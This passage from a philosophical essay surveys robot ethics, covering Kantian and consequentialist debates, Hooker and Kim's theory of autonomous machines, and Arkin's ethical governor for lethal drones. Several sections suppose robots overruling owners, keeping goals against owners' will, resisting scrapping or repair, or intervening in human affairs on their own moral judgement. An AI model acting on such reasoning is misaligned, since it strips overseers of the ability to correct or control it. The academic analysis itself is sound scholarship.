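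The philosopher Daniel Dennett recommends erring on the side of generosity, because it would be terrible to treat a sentient being as a mere thing. Bryson answers that generosity also has drawbacks. People have limited time for relationships, and they could spend an hour with a friend instead of devoting it to a robot. Organisations can also use machines to escape responsibility. Her example is an unstaffed railway station where a train fails to stop and nobody is there to apologise or find the passengers a taxi to the airport.

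This argument applies even to intelligent robots. Bryson counts an action as moral if the agent has alternatives, its society prefers one of them, and the agent can recognise that one and act accordingly. She has no doubt that engineers can program or train machines to recognise socially acceptable actions. But she objects to building machines that we would have to hold responsible for choosing badly. If a dog kills a child, its owner may be guilty of negligence, and she sees no reason to treat the owner of a robot differently. The principles that she and other British researchers wrote for the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council in 2011 likewise state that humans, not robots, are responsible agents.

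### A Kantian argument for holding robots back

Bryson's argument is mostly about who gains and who loses. Benossi and Bernecker (2024), in *A Kantian Perspective on Robot Ethics*, reach a similar policy from Kant's theory of the will. They begin with a dilemma for manufacturers. People want robots for work that is dull, dirty or dangerous, but it would be immoral to exploit a person for such work, so a robot that became a person would be less useful. They assume for the sake of argument that engineers could build robots with general intelligence equal to a human's, and ask whether such robots could be moral agents.

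Benossi and Bernecker are not convinced by two common reasons for denying that robots can be morally responsible. The first is that robots have no emotions. But we hold psychopaths responsible despite their abnormal emotional lives, and we do not hold infants responsible even though they have emotions. The second is that a robot's program leaves it no alternative. Benossi and Bernecker respond with a well-known example from Harry Frankfurt. Black wants Jones to kill Smith, and has a device that will take over Jones's brain if Jones is about to decide against it. Jones decides on the murder by himself, so Black never uses the device. Jones could not have avoided killing Smith, yet many philosophers consider him responsible. A robot might likewise be responsible even if its program leaves it no alternative.

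Kant's own standard is harder to meet. He distinguishes a holy will, such as God's, which always agrees with the moral law, from a human will, which can be tempted away from it. Benossi and Bernecker doubt that a robot could have a holy will, because its rules can conflict. A driverless car, for instance, may have to protect lives while keeping its passengers comfortable. A robot with a will more like ours would need some way for duty to affect it. In humans, Kant gives this role to moral feeling, conscience, love of one's neighbour and self-respect.

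Both kinds of will also require autonomy. Benossi and Bernecker adopt Pauline Kleingeld and Marcus Willaschek's interpretation, on which people do not invent the moral law but do make it binding on themselves. Benossi and Bernecker deny that a robot could do even this, because its principles ultimately come from someone else, whether engineers wrote them or the robot learned them from experience.

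This step is open to question. People learn their principles from parents and teachers, and on the interpretation that Benossi and Bernecker adopt, an agent can be autonomous without having created the law, as long as it can make the law binding on itself. They assert that robots cannot do this, but give little independent argument for the claim.

Benossi and Bernecker then ask whether people may prevent robots from becoming moral persons. The obvious comparison is with a child, whose moral development Kant thinks we must not obstruct. The Kantian Allen Wood goes further and argues that we should respect beings that have only the potential for reason or some of its preconditions, including animals, which have preferences and act on them. Christine Korsgaard, also a Kantian, argues that animals are ends in themselves because they can recognise things as good or bad. Benossi and Bernecker reply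 that robots do not qualify even on these broader views. A child has potential reason and a dog has desires that nobody programmed, but any sign of pain or desire in a robot would result from human design.

Benossi and Bernecker conclude that restricting robots passes both of Kant's main tests. We can imagine and will a world in which everyone stops robots from becoming persons, whereas a world in which everyone did this to children would destroy humanity's capacity for moral action. Restricting a robot, unlike stunting a child, also shows no disrespect for rational nature, as long as the people who do it respect human life and reason. The same principle limits how people may use the robots. Benossi and Bernecker reject robots that kill people, even to spare soldiers psychological trauma, and robots that would make other people superfluous or reduce them to servitude.

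Benossi and Bernecker argue that we may limit robots to choosing means because robots lack even the beginnings of practical reason. If a robot had those beginnings, the comparison with the child would apply again, and their argument would no longer justify the limit.

### Tonkens's challenge

In 2009 the philosopher Ryan Tonkens asked what would follow if engineers tried to build a robot that lived by Kant's ethics. He addressed the question to machine ethics, the field that tries to build machines capable of acting morally. Two of his critics, Rosas, in *The holy will of ethical machines*, and White, in *Autonomous Reboot*, set out his reasoning in detail. It can be put in six steps:

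1. Engineers set out to build a robot that is a moral agent by Kant's standard.
2. Such an agent must be both rational and free, and a free agent is able to act wrongly.
3. The engineers want a robot that never acts wrongly, so they make it follow its rules without exception. It is rational but not free.
4. They also make it for human purposes and do not intend to give it the rights and respect that Kant's principle of humanity requires. They therefore treat it merely as a means.
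5. A Kantian who builds the robot thus violates Kant's principles.
6. The robot reasons from the same principles, so it may come to the same conclusion about its own existence.

Tonkens calls creating a rational agent without freedom "morally abhorrent" from a Kantian point of view. He suggests that, in the worst case, the robot might fall into moral paralysis or destroy itself to preserve morality in the world.

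White presents the challenge as a dilemma in which engineers either fail to build a Kantian agent and have a machine that will always need human direction, or succeed and commit a moral wrong. Anyone who wants robots to remain instruments would be content with the first outcome. Bryson regards Tonkens's point about the well-being of robots as very similar to her own.

Tonkens's claim that the robot is unfree is in some tension, though, with his claim that its makers wrong it. If Kantian dignity requires the capacity for morality, an unfree robot may have no dignity to violate, and using it merely as a means would be no worse than using a hammer. The accusation is stronger if Kant is interpreted as holding that any being able to set ends rationally deserves respect. Makers could then wrong a robot that has this ability, even if they had denied it moral freedom.

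Rosas rejects all of Tonkens's reasons for calling the robot unfree, including the claim that a program determines its decisions. As a compatibilist, Rosas thinks freedom can exist in a world governed by causal laws. Two robots that began with the same program could learn different procedures and come to make different choices. He argues that the freedom that matters morally is the ability to recognise one's interests and defend them when a society makes its rules.

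Tonkens also objects that humans would choose the robot's purpose. Rosas answers that people, too, choose from possibilities they did not create. He also thinks Tonkens wrongly imagines robots with only one job, such as soldiers or clowns at children's parties. Because demand for different jobs changes, manufacturers would have good reason to make robots that could learn several professions. A robot clown that was no longer needed could ask to retrain. If its makers refused, Rosas thinks it would more likely consider them irrational or immoral than despair over its own existence.

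The remaining reason is that the robot could not act wrongly. Rosas compares such a robot with Kant's holy will, which is free even though nothing tempts it to do wrong, but Benossi and Bernecker think a robot without temptations would still lack autonomy. Reliable good behaviour therefore does not settle whether the robot is autonomous.

Rosas's defence creates a new problem for anyone who wants to build such robots. A robot without our evolved selfishness might be morally better than we are, and would know it. It might condemn how we handle climate change or industrial meat production, and perhaps try to intervene. Its makers could block its ability to judge humans, but Rosas thinks they would then have created the morally abhorrent creature that Tonkens feared. This problem is a strong practical argument for building only instruments, such as route-finding drones, because they make no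 moral judgements.

White accepts much of Tonkens's reading of Kant, including the claim that a real Kantian agent must be able to act wrongly, but he considers it un-Kantian to aim for perfectly reliable rule-followers. He compares engineers with parents, whose children grow into autonomy, and argues that we are morally required to create fully autonomous artificial agents and to give human rights to the right kinds of machine. A duty to create them is much harder to defend than a permission, but the comparison with parents weakens Tonkens's accusation. A couple who hope their son will take over the farm need not be treating him merely as a means, provided he is free to leave. Likewise, whether engineers treat a robot merely as a means may depend on what they let it do once it is built.

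A builder could also give a robot moral skills without trying to make it a Kantian agent. Formosa and Ryan argue in *Making Moral Machines* that there are strong reasons to continue developing artificial moral agents responsibly, since robots are entering complex social settings. Benossi and Bernecker mention nursing highly infectious patients as one possible use. They also cite Amanda Sharkey's doubts about whether a robot bartender could tell whom to refuse. A nursing robot could be considerate and honest while pursuing goals set by a hospital, so the case for building robots as instruments is compatible with giving them moral skills.

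### Servants who want to serve

Suppose a mountain rescue service can buy one of two new drones. The first is excellent at finding routes but has no wishes of its own. The second has a mind capable of forming its own projects, but its makers have ensured that it will only ever want to deliver insulin. Bryson's argument supports buying the first. Critics of designed servitude would call the second a slave, even though its owner will never need to force it to work.

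The makers of the first drone don't seem to have wronged anyone. They haven't taken any ends away from it, just as a couple who choose not to have children haven't taken a life away from a child. The makers of the second drone seem more like parents who drug a child to remove her ambition. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the child existed before her parents drugged her, while the drone never existed without its fixed desire.

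In *The Ethics of Robot Servitude* (2007), the philosopher Steve Petersen argues that it could be permissible to make robots as intelligent as we are and design them to want to serve us. A robot that loves doing laundry gets what it wants when someone gives it laundry to do. It did not choose this desire, but people don't choose to want food or company either.

Petersen's critics reply that his argument would also allow genetic engineers to design humans who long to be servants, which most people find appalling. He answers that few ethical theories can easily explain why even this would be wrong, and that the explanations they offer fail for robots. For example, one might say that the engineers diverted a human being from the life human nature would otherwise have given her, but a robot has no such prior nature.

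Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza take the opposite view in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom* (2020). They argue that if people build machines that deserve as much moral consideration as humans, they should give those machines self-respect and the freedom to explore values other than the ones their makers selfishly impose. They are especially worried about machines that cheerfully sacrifice themselves. One of their examples is a conscious space probe designed to want to fly into the sun for science. The probe goes happily, but it seems to value its own life far too little.

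The laundry robot, like the subservient housewife, passes Frankfurt's test for personal autonomy. Petersen's defence is most convincing to someone who thinks that satisfying an agent's desires is what matters, however the agent acquired them. Schwitzgebel and Garza also care whether the agent could come to want something else.

Their demand would still let makers give a robot a strong initial liking for laundry, much as parents pass on a love of music. The robot might keep that liking after careful thought, but it would have to be able to conclude that it had better things to do. It would not have this freedom if its makers had rigged its reflection to reach the same answer every time.

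Bryson's remarks about distress do not fully answer Schwitzgebel and Garza. In reply to Rosas, she argues that evolution may have made subordination painful for social animals, but engineers can design a subservient robot that does not feel this pain. Schwitzgebel and Garza's sun probe feels no pain either, and its contentment is part of what makes the case troubling. Bryson therefore needs her more basic claim that builders can avoid making a moral patient at all. Avoiding this would also be safer for an owner who wants dependable service, since a servant that is free to reconsider its values may resign.

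A buyer may not be able to tell which of the two drones is for sale. According to Bales, Moosavi argued in 2023 that there is no reason to think future AI systems will have moral status, but set aside systems with the full range of human mental capacities, including consciousness, which are the systems at issue here. Bales doubts that we can confidently rule out such systems over long periods. Schwitzgebel and Garza recommend caution where theories of consciousness and ethics conflict over how to treat a machine. One cautious response would be to build only machines that clearly belong with the first drone.

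### Limits on semi-autonomous machines

Most robots are much simpler than the laundry lover or the sun probe. Rieder, Hutler and Mathews, in *Artificial Intelligence in Service of Human Needs*, call present and near-future machines semi-autonomous agents, because their ability to choose and act is limited in several ways. They compare these machines with animals, children and people with diminished capacities, and argue from the differences that developers should give them principles and restrictions that protect human interests. But developers may do this only if they are not aiming at human-level autonomy, which Rieder and colleagues think may be wrong to create even if it becomes possible.

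Raising a child shows why the aim might matter. A father may forbid his six-year-old to cross a main road alone for her sake, expecting to relax the rule as she grows up. If he taught her only what was useful to him and meant to keep her obedient as an adult, he would be preparing her for servitude. The rescue service's drone will never grow up, so rules that serve only the service do it no such harm. A developer who hoped to turn the drone into a self-directed agent would be in a position more like the father's.

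Two companies could therefore sell identical drones with identical restrictions, and only one of them would be justified in restricting its drones purely for human benefit. This may seem odd, because the two companies' drones do not differ in their interests today. The condition is easier to defend if it applies to the whole course of development. A company that plans to create an agent with its own ends has to consider what that agent will be owed, and cannot assume that controls suitable for a tool will still be acceptable once the tool has become something more. Even if it has not yet created such an agent, the company would have to give up that plan to rely on the argument for instruments.

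## The case for robots that set their own ends

A robot that never chooses its own goals can still choose terrible means. A care robot asked to make dinner might put its owner's cat in the microwave. The example comes from John Hooker and Tae Wan Kim, business ethicists at Carnegie Mellon University, who think the remedy is to give machines more autonomy of the right kind. In *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, Hooker (2018) argues that a machine with real autonomy could not act unethically. Hooker and Kim (2019) developed the argument in an *AI Magazine* article with the same title.

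They complain that engineers confuse autonomy with independence, citing Luck and d'Inverno's motivation-based definition as an example. An autonomous choice needs a rational basis. A pupil who insists that two and two make five and calls this his autonomous choice has misunderstood autonomy, and so has a student who says the same about her opinion that harming the innocent is ethical. The difference matters for safety because a merely independent machine could ignore any code of ethics that the law made its manufacturer install.

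### An argument from reasons

The argument runs as follows:

1. Behaviour is an autonomous action only if the agent's reasons for it can explain it.
2. Reasons can explain an action only if they are coherent.
3. Reasons are universal. If they justify an action for one agent, they justify it for every agent to whom they apply.
4. The reasons behind unethical behaviour contradict themselves when the agent applies them to everyone.
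5. Unethical behaviour is therefore never autonomous action.
6. A truly autonomous machine therefore acts ethically.

A mosquito's bite is mere behaviour with only a biological explanation, since nobody could reasonably suppose that the mosquito weighed its options. A man's hiccup is mere behaviour too. But if he holds his breath because he has heard that this stops hiccups, both his nerves and muscles and his reasons explain what he does. The explanation by reasons makes it an action, even if the reasons are poor, as long as they are coherent enough to explain what he did. A robot's behaviour could also have both kinds of explanation, even if an engineer could predict all of it from the program.

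Suppose a robot lies to its owner only because deceiving her is convenient. By step 3, it must accept that everyone should lie whenever deception is convenient. As with Kant's lying borrower, the lies would stop working if everyone told them, so the robot's reason would no longer support lying. Hooker concludes that the robot has both adopted and rejected the same policy. He assumes that others copy the robot in order to test its reason, and does not predict that they will. He also holds that the robot has not acted at all, because incoherent reasons explain nothing.

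Hooker calls this test the generalization principle. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, write it in logical notation:

◇ₐ P(∀x(C(x) ⇒ₓ A(x)) ∧ C(a) ∧ A(a))

Here *a* is the agent, C stands for its reasons and A for its action. The arrow means that an agent takes those reasons to justify the action, P means "it is physically possible that", and the diamond means that *a* can rationally believe what follows. The agent must be able to rationally believe that it could still take the action for the same reasons if everyone with those reasons acted on them. A shoplifter who takes a watch because he wants it and can get away with it fails the test. If everyone stole for those reasons, shops would tighten security and he could not get away with it. Applying the principle therefore requires factual knowledge, in this case of how shopkeepers respond to theft.

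The principle does not forbid every lie. Office workers in Amsterdam told the Nazi police that they did not know where Anne Frank's family was, although the family was hiding in the same building. They lied to keep the police from finding out, and they would have succeeded even if everyone with the same reason had lied and the police had stopped believing anyone.

### What an owner owes a household robot

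Hooker imagines owning a robot that does the housework. When it leaves the dishes and he asks why, it explains that its joints have begun to rust and that its mechanic has told it to stay away from water until it gets a protective coating. If he can routinely have such exchanges, he can rationally regard the robot as an agent. It doesn't need feelings. It also doesn't need a reason for every movement of its arms, since people too do some things out of habit, such as brushing their teeth.

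He could also regard the conversation as a clever performance by a machine. Hooker is not certain that this would be irrational. He argues only that people who choose to deal with a machine as an agent, and can reasonably explain its behaviour by its reasons, must give it what they owe any agent. He assumes that people will make this choice. Bryson would advise them not to. She could accept his reasoning and still tell manufacturers not to build machines that invite such treatment.

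An owner who has made the choice must respect the robot's autonomy, which for Hooker means respecting its action plans. An action plan is a decision together with its conditions. A woman might plan to cross the road if she wants to catch a bus, the stop is on the other side and no cars are coming. If her robot pulls her back from an oncoming car, it does not violate her autonomy, because her plan did not include walking in front of a car. Under Hooker's principle of autonomy, an agent must not adopt a plan that it is rationally bound to see as inconsistent with another agent's ethical plan. An owner who overrides her robot's plans must accept that the robot could have the same reasons to override hers. She would then be endorsing interference with the plan she was carrying out.

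The owner therefore may not lock a well-behaved robot in a cupboard against its will while she is on holiday. But if it does nothing in her absence except destroy the furniture, she may lock it up, because its unethical behaviour does not count as action, so locking it up interferes with no action. Hooker calls this minimal interference. If the robot also mops the kitchen and cleans the toilet, locking it up would prevent that work too, so she should instead install a fix that stops it whenever it starts to damage the furniture.

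Installing the fix may mean powering the robot down, which interrupts its good work. Hooker compares this with surgery, to which patients consent. A defective robot cannot carry out its duties, so it may have an obligation to accept repair, and a fully autonomous robot would meet that obligation by consenting. Under Hooker's theory, an owner can't call every act of disobedience a defect, since a robot that leaves the dishes because of rust is acting on a coherent reason.

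Sometimes people cannot stop wrongdoing without also preventing innocent actions. For example, tying up a burglar who is wrecking a house also stops him from doing many things he has a right to do. Hooker thinks the householder may still tie him up without violating his autonomy if she must conclude that he would do the same to her if their positions were reversed. The burglar has then given implied consent, provided that consenting is itself a coherent plan. By the same reasoning, a robot that would confine a violent owner has implicitly consented to being confined if it becomes violent itself. The coercion may still be wrong on other grounds.

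An owner may not scrap her robot because it is obsolete or sometimes malfunctions, since killing an agent is inconsistent with all of that agent's plans. She has to have it repaired. Hooker admits that the world might fill up with obsolete machines that nobody may destroy. Engineers could try to make them mortal, but a machine clever enough to be autonomous might work out how to replace its own parts. He suggests that immortal machines would limit their own numbers because overpopulation would be unethical. A family that just wants clean dishes therefore has good reason to buy a dishwasher instead of an autonomous robot.

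### Goals that designers implant

Hooker claims that autonomous machines are the best kind, but not that people should try to build them. Hooker and Kim likewise deny any implication that such machines can or should be developed. Hooker compares the risk of building them to that of raising children to be autonomous, some of whom become "clever scoundrels". He recommends safeguards against malfunction and wants engineers to develop ethical programming now, so it is ready before machines become superintelligent.

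He also thinks designers could keep considerable influence. Ethics rules out incoherent plans but allows many kinds of lives, so designers could give a machine any personality they liked and implant goals for it to pursue, as long as the goals were ethical. The machine would still be autonomous in his sense because it would act on coherent reasons. He says nature and society predetermine people's reasons in much the same way.

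A robot with implanted goals does not clearly have autonomy of ends. If engineers gave a rescue drone the goal of delivering insulin and then made it truly autonomous in Hooker's sense, it could refuse to carry a bomb, and it would give up any implanted goal that turned out to be unethical. But the theory would not require it to consider whether delivering insulin is the best use of its life. Petersen's laundry robot could also meet Hooker's standard, but Schwitzgebel and Garza would want it to be free to discover other values.

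Even so, the drone would do more than screen its orders on moral grounds. Hooker warns that if people's preferences change, they may find their machines working against them. This suggests that an owner could not simply type in a new goal, as the pilot of the route-finding drone can. Replacing an ethical goal against the drone's will would interfere with its action plans. The drone would own its goals roughly as people own values they learned as children, although it might be less able to outgrow them. Hooker's argument therefore supports letting a robot reject bad ends and keep good ones, but offers little support for letting it invent new ones.

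### Ethical by definition

Hooker acknowledges that he defines away the problem of identifying ethical actions, since he counts every real action as ethical. His conclusion is therefore less reassuring than it sounds. If a robot crushed a child to death for incoherent reasons, this would count as mere behaviour, like a hiccup or a mosquito's bite, but the harm would be the same. People who fear autonomous machines can restate their fear as a fear of powerful machines that merely behave.

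Hooker says that an autonomous machine would not reprogram itself to get around ethics, because doing so would be unethical. The same difficulty arises here, since this holds only while the machine remains autonomous in his sense. His definition cannot prevent a fault from ending that autonomy.

Hooker and Kim anticipate the objection that they offer no engineering solution, and reply that a better concept of autonomy has to come first. Their definition still gives engineers a goal. A truly autonomous machine must produce reasons for its actions that others can examine, and it must be able to imagine what would happen if everyone acted on those reasons. The output of a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, does not meet this standard by itself, because it causes the robot's behaviour without giving a reason for it. Hooker and Kim call building such a machine "an extremely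 daunting challenge" and suggest that engineers may succeed only in limited domains such as driving or household chores.

A deeper problem is the move from explanation to justification. A detective can explain the watch theft by saying that the thief wanted a watch and thought no one would catch him. Failing the generalization principle may show that these reasons don't justify the theft, but not that they fail to explain it. Hooker needs them to fail as an explanation too, because otherwise the thief has still acted, though wrongly. An egoist could also accept that everyone has an equally good reason to steal while hoping that other people don't act on it. To rule this out, Hooker has to hold that choosing for oneself means choosing for everyone, which the egoist denies.

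### Consistent reasons for terrible ends

Suppose a self-directed drone aims to empty an alpine valley of people so that the forest can return, and decides to kill the inhabitants. Its plan serves a terrible end but is still consistent in the sense the generalization principle requires, because the valley would empty sooner if every agent with this aim did the same.

Hooker would answer that the drone violates the principle of autonomy, since its plan is inconsistent with everything the inhabitants intend to do. Even if their farming is unethical, and interfering with unethical plans is no violation, killing them would also prevent all their ethical plans. Hooker and Kim set a similar limit for a robot companion, which would still sometimes overrule its owner. It may grab his arm to stop him stealing a phone, but may not lock him in a closet to stop him falsifying his tax return.

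A third principle requires agents to choose, from the actions the other principles allow, one that they can rationally believe will do the most good. Kim and colleagues derive it from the idea that anyone who values something for its own sake, such as happiness, must value it for everyone. This works well for beings that want to be happy. But a drone that valued only forests for their own sake would seem committed to promoting forests for everyone. Human beings would then depend almost entirely on the principle of autonomy for protection. Hooker's theory is therefore compatible with the view that a highly intelligent machine could have almost any final goal, but it depends on every such machine accepting the limits he places on pursuing that goal.

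An agent could also try to pass the tests by describing its reasons very narrowly. A designer might tell a driverless ambulance to use its siren for a non-emergency trip between two particular addresses between 9 and 10 in the morning, because it would arrive sooner. Other drivers would hardly notice if everyone followed such a specific rule, and the designer could write thousands of them. Hooker and Kim reply that the real reason is to save time on non-emergency trips. If all ambulances used their sirens for that reason, drivers would ignore them and the sirens would save no time. This reply is convincing when someone can identify the real reason. With a neural network, the designer would have to work out what would happen if every ambulance followed the network.

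The philosopher Fritz McDonald thinks the principles allow some wrongs even when agents apply them honestly. His paper *AI, alignment, and the categorical imperative* (2022) criticises the version that Hooker, Kim and Donaldson developed in related papers. He imagines a society in which everyone owns a driverless car and agrees that, in an unavoidable crash, a car may swerve into pedestrians if they are fewer than its passengers. Everyone could follow this policy, it saves the most lives, and all have consented, yet McDonald thinks it uses the pedestrians merely as a means. Hooker could accept the policy as a fair bargain among people who are sometimes passengers and sometimes pedestrians. Critics who find it abhorrent will want to add Kant's principle of humanity, though McDonald doubts that present machines could recognise a person or tell when a person is being used merely as a means.

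McDonald also finds the principle of autonomy too strict. If two party guests both want the last slice of brie, the one who takes it first does nothing wrong, although he frustrates the other's plan. Hooker's idea of action plans may answer this objection, because the guests' plans do not conflict if each plans to take the slice only if it is still there.

### Incentives in place of responsibility

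Parents don't go to prison for crimes their grown-up children commit. By the same reasoning, it may seem that the designers of autonomous robots should escape blame for what the robots do, which would leave the public without protection. Hooker responds by separating autonomy from responsibility. Because physical and social causes determine the behaviour of every agent, human or artificial, he would ask which incentives lead to ethical behaviour instead of who is ultimately responsible. People could still judge an action right or wrong.

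For robots, this means repairing ethical defects and sometimes making designers pay for harm even if they took every precaution. American product law already has such a rule, called strict liability, for manufacturers whose defective products cause harm. The price of the product then includes the cost of accidents, which may lead companies and customers to make better decisions. Formosa and Ryan describe another scheme, in which everyone who uses a driverless car pays a tax or insurance premium to cover the risk to others. Strict liability gives the manufacturer a stronger reason to prevent accidents than this scheme does. Neither arrangement satisfies people who want to see a particular wrongdoer punished.

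Robots themselves might respond to blame. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that punishing them is not totally absurd, because engineers could build military robots that were sensitive to moral considerations and human criticism, even if the robots felt no pain. By Hooker's standard, punishing them would be justified only by whether it improved their behaviour. His approach suits compensation well, but it also removes the usual objection to punishing someone who is not at fault. He says that incentives must respect autonomy, and this principle would have to limit punishment in the way that ideas of guilt and innocence normally do.

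### Moral machines or safe machines

Many researchers in machine ethics have a more modest aim than Hooker's. They want to build artificial moral agents, which can make moral judgements without human help in the moment. People could still set all of these machines' goals, so the arguments for building them support giving robots something like Hooker's check on their reasons, but not letting robots choose their own goals.

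In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) reject the usual arguments for building machines that can reason morally. One argument is that robots in hospitals and homes will inevitably need moral reasoning. They respond with the example of Corti, a program that listens to emergency calls for signs of a heart attack but leaves a human operator to decide what to do. Another argument is that moral reasoning would stop robots from hurting people. They answer that lawnmowers have guards and lift doors have sensors to prevent injuries, and nobody thinks these machines need moral reasoning. They add that if a machine is too unpredictable to be safe, people can restrict where it operates.

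Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also doubt that machines would judge well. A car could be designed not to start if its driver has been drinking, but a woman who has had a few drinks may need that car to escape a violent partner. Ethical theories conflict on what the car should do. Even if machines became better moral reasoners than people, relying on them might weaken people's own moral skills. They call for a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills.

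Part of this dispute is about what "artificial moral agent" means. In a joint reply by machine ethicists and commentators, Fossa, Neely and colleagues (2019) count a machine as implicitly ethical if its designers built it to avoid unethical consequences. By that definition, a safe robot may already be an artificial moral agent. Formosa and Ryan reserve the term for machines that represent moral considerations explicitly and act on them, so their disagreement with van Wynsberghe and Robbins is about more than definitions.

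Formosa and Ryan agree that a toaster needs only to be safe, but argue that safety is not enough for some robots. A driverless car may have to choose which of two people to protect before a human could intervene. A robot that is merely safe avoids harming people but will not pull anyone out of a river. Safety can also conflict with other values, as when a patient refuses medicine. Robbins has suggested confining driverless cars to zones without pedestrians or human drivers. Formosa and Ryan reply that this could cost lives, because everyone outside the zones would still depend on human drivers, whom they expect to be more dangerous than driverless cars. A car that could consider the situation of the woman escaping her partner might serve her better than one with a fixed rule. Formosa and Ryan take the loss of moral skill seriously, but see it as a reason to limit which decisions people hand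 over.

The case for robots that set their own ends is strongest where designers cannot settle the moral question in advance. Hooker and Kim's example of a patient who refuses medicine may not be such a case. In their example, a nursing-home robot is instructed to report refusals to the staff. Reporting does not in itself violate the patient's autonomy, even if she wants to keep her refusal secret. But if she becomes disoriented without the medicine and the staff stop her from going out as she had planned, the report interferes with her action plan. Hooker and Kim therefore propose that the robot report a refusal only if the patient agreed to this policy when she entered the home. The designers can apply the principle of autonomy themselves and write this condition into the robot's instructions, so the robot needs neither moral reasoning nor ends of its own.

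## The case for letting robots decide when to use lethal force

If designers can tell a nursing robot in advance when to report a patient, they might also be able to tell a weapon in advance whom it may attack. Several roboticists and philosophers argue that they should try. They think armies may let a weapon kill without a human approving each target, as long as the weapon would obey the laws of war better than soldiers do.

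These writers defend letting a weapon operate unsupervised toward a goal set by a commander, not letting it choose its own goals. Gros, Tessier and Pichevin, in *Ethics and Authority Sharing for Autonomous Armed Robots*, describe robot autonomy as autonomy "of means, not of end". They think a robot that set its own goals would probably be unsuitable for the battlefield, because armies use robots partly to control their goals throughout a mission. For example, a general who wants a radar destroyed would have little use for a weapon that might decide not to attack it.

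### Arkin's comparison with soldiers

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin made the best-known version of the argument. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), he claims that armed robots, though imperfect, could eventually behave more ethically than human soldiers can, and that fewer civilians would die as a result.

A soldier at a checkpoint who sees a car coming fast has to guess whether the driver is a bomber, and he may die if he waits. A robot can wait, because the army loses only a machine if the driver is a bomber. It also doesn't have to feel fear, or anger at a friend's death. Arkin adds that robots could avoid "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress fit new information to what they already believe. This may have contributed to the American warship USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. He also expects robots to have better sensors,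 to combine more information before firing, and to report crimes by the soldiers they work with.

His evidence of how soldiers behave comes from a 2006 report by the US Army Surgeon General's office on soldiers and marines who had served in Iraq.

| Response | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that troops should treat noncombatants with dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant | 45% | 60% |
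| Agreed that they would report a comrade for needlessly damaging private property | 43% | 30% |
| Had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

About 10 per cent of the troops admitted mistreating noncombatants, and 17 per cent thought they should treat all noncombatants as insurgents. Well over a third would allow torture to save a comrade or get important information. Troops with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to mistreat noncombatants as those with low levels.

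These figures give good reason to doubt that training alone makes soldiers obey the law. But "mistreating" meant unnecessarily hitting or kicking someone or damaging property. The survey findings that Arkin quotes do not show how often troops shot people they should have spared, which is the rate a robot would have to improve on.

Arkin also cites a finding from the Second World War that complicates his case. Of 400 American soldiers interviewed, only 15 per cent had fired at enemy positions during an engagement, although 80 per cent had had the opportunity. Historians have disputed this figure, but if many soldiers are reluctant to kill, replacing them with robots would remove that restraint along with their anger and fear.

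### The ethical governor

Arkin would keep a robot within the law using software called an ethical governor, named after the device that stops a steam engine from running too fast. It sits between the software that proposes an attack and the machinery that carries it out. His laboratory at Georgia Tech built a prototype for a simulated drone. One part of the prototype's memory held the laws of war, and another held the rules of engagement, which are the orders governing when force is allowed on a particular mission.

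The governor checks a proposed attack as follows:

1. It confirms that the drone has authority to use lethal force, that the attack is militarily necessary and that someone has accepted responsibility.
2. It checks whether the drone has identified the target with enough certainty. People set the threshold before the mission.
3. It compares the attack with every active prohibition. A single violation blocks the attack.
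4. It looks for a rule of engagement that requires the attack. If there is none, the drone does not fire.
5. It searches the available weapons and release points for the combination that would do the least collateral damage. If even this would be too much for a target of that importance, it blocks the attack.

Once someone has authorised force, the remaining conditions can be written as a single test:

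Fire only if D ∧ ¬(F₁ ∨ F₂ ∨ …) ∧ (O₁ ∨ O₂ ∨ …) ∧ h ≤ L(m)

D means the drone has identified the target with enough certainty. Each F is a violated prohibition, and each O is a rule that requires the attack. The expected collateral damage is h, and L(m) is the most the governor allows for a target of military importance m.

In one simulation, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral inside a zone where it was allowed to attack. The governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as protected cultural property. In another, an enemy convoy was between a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor rejected a release point from which a bomb would have damaged the hospital, and found one that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi, which its table of limits allowed. The researchers had made up the values in the table for the demonstration, but in a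 real weapon someone would have to decide in advance how many civilian deaths to allow when attacking a target such as a convoy.

Dennis (2020), in *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, notes that the governor can veto and guide targeting decisions but does not let the weapon change its goal. When the governor blocked an attack in the prototype, the drone resumed its mission.

The governor can make the wrong decision if it receives wrong information. If the sensors had confidently classified wedding guests as enemy soldiers, the governor could have approved an attack on the wedding. Its designers assumed that accurate identification would become possible. Arkin himself says the "daunting problems" that remain include telling combatants from noncombatants, turning treaties into rules a machine can use, and making clear who is responsible for what the machine does.

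### Probably good news

The philosopher Vincent Müller (2016) defends autonomous weapons in *Autonomous Killer Robots Are Probably Good News* by weighing their overall consequences. He starts from two requirements of international law. Distinction requires an attacker to tell combatants from civilians, and proportionality requires that harm to civilians not be excessive relative to the military aim. A weapon that cannot meet these requirements is already illegal to use, so he sees no need for a special ban. Whether robots can meet them is an empirical question that depends on where people use them.

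Phalanx, an automated gun that defends ships, has been in use since the 1970s. A commander sets it to fire freely only when any fast, missile-like object is nearly certain to be hostile. The commander therefore judges proportionality beforehand, and the gun decides only what to shoot. A commander could similarly send an armed drone over an area of sea where only enemy warships were likely to be. In 2016 Müller thought it relatively feasible to build weapons that could recognise tanks or submarines, but he expected that telling individual combatants from civilians would remain very difficult for some time.

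Where robots can meet the legal requirements, he expects them to make war less terrible. They do not rape, and they do not kill out of anger or fear. They can hold their fire until someone shoots at them. They can also record everything they do, which would help courts convict war criminals and, in his view, narrow the responsibility gap that critics fear.

Müller qualifies the claim that robots commit no deliberate crimes with the words "unless programmed to do so", which is a large exception. He counts it as an advantage that robots follow orders more closely than soldiers do, but this would also help a government that orders a massacre. A governor would stop the massacre only if the government had installed one and could not switch it off. Müller therefore wants binding technical standards and a clear chain of command, and would make it a war crime to manufacture or distribute weapons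 that don't meet the standards.

### Whether the risk is fair

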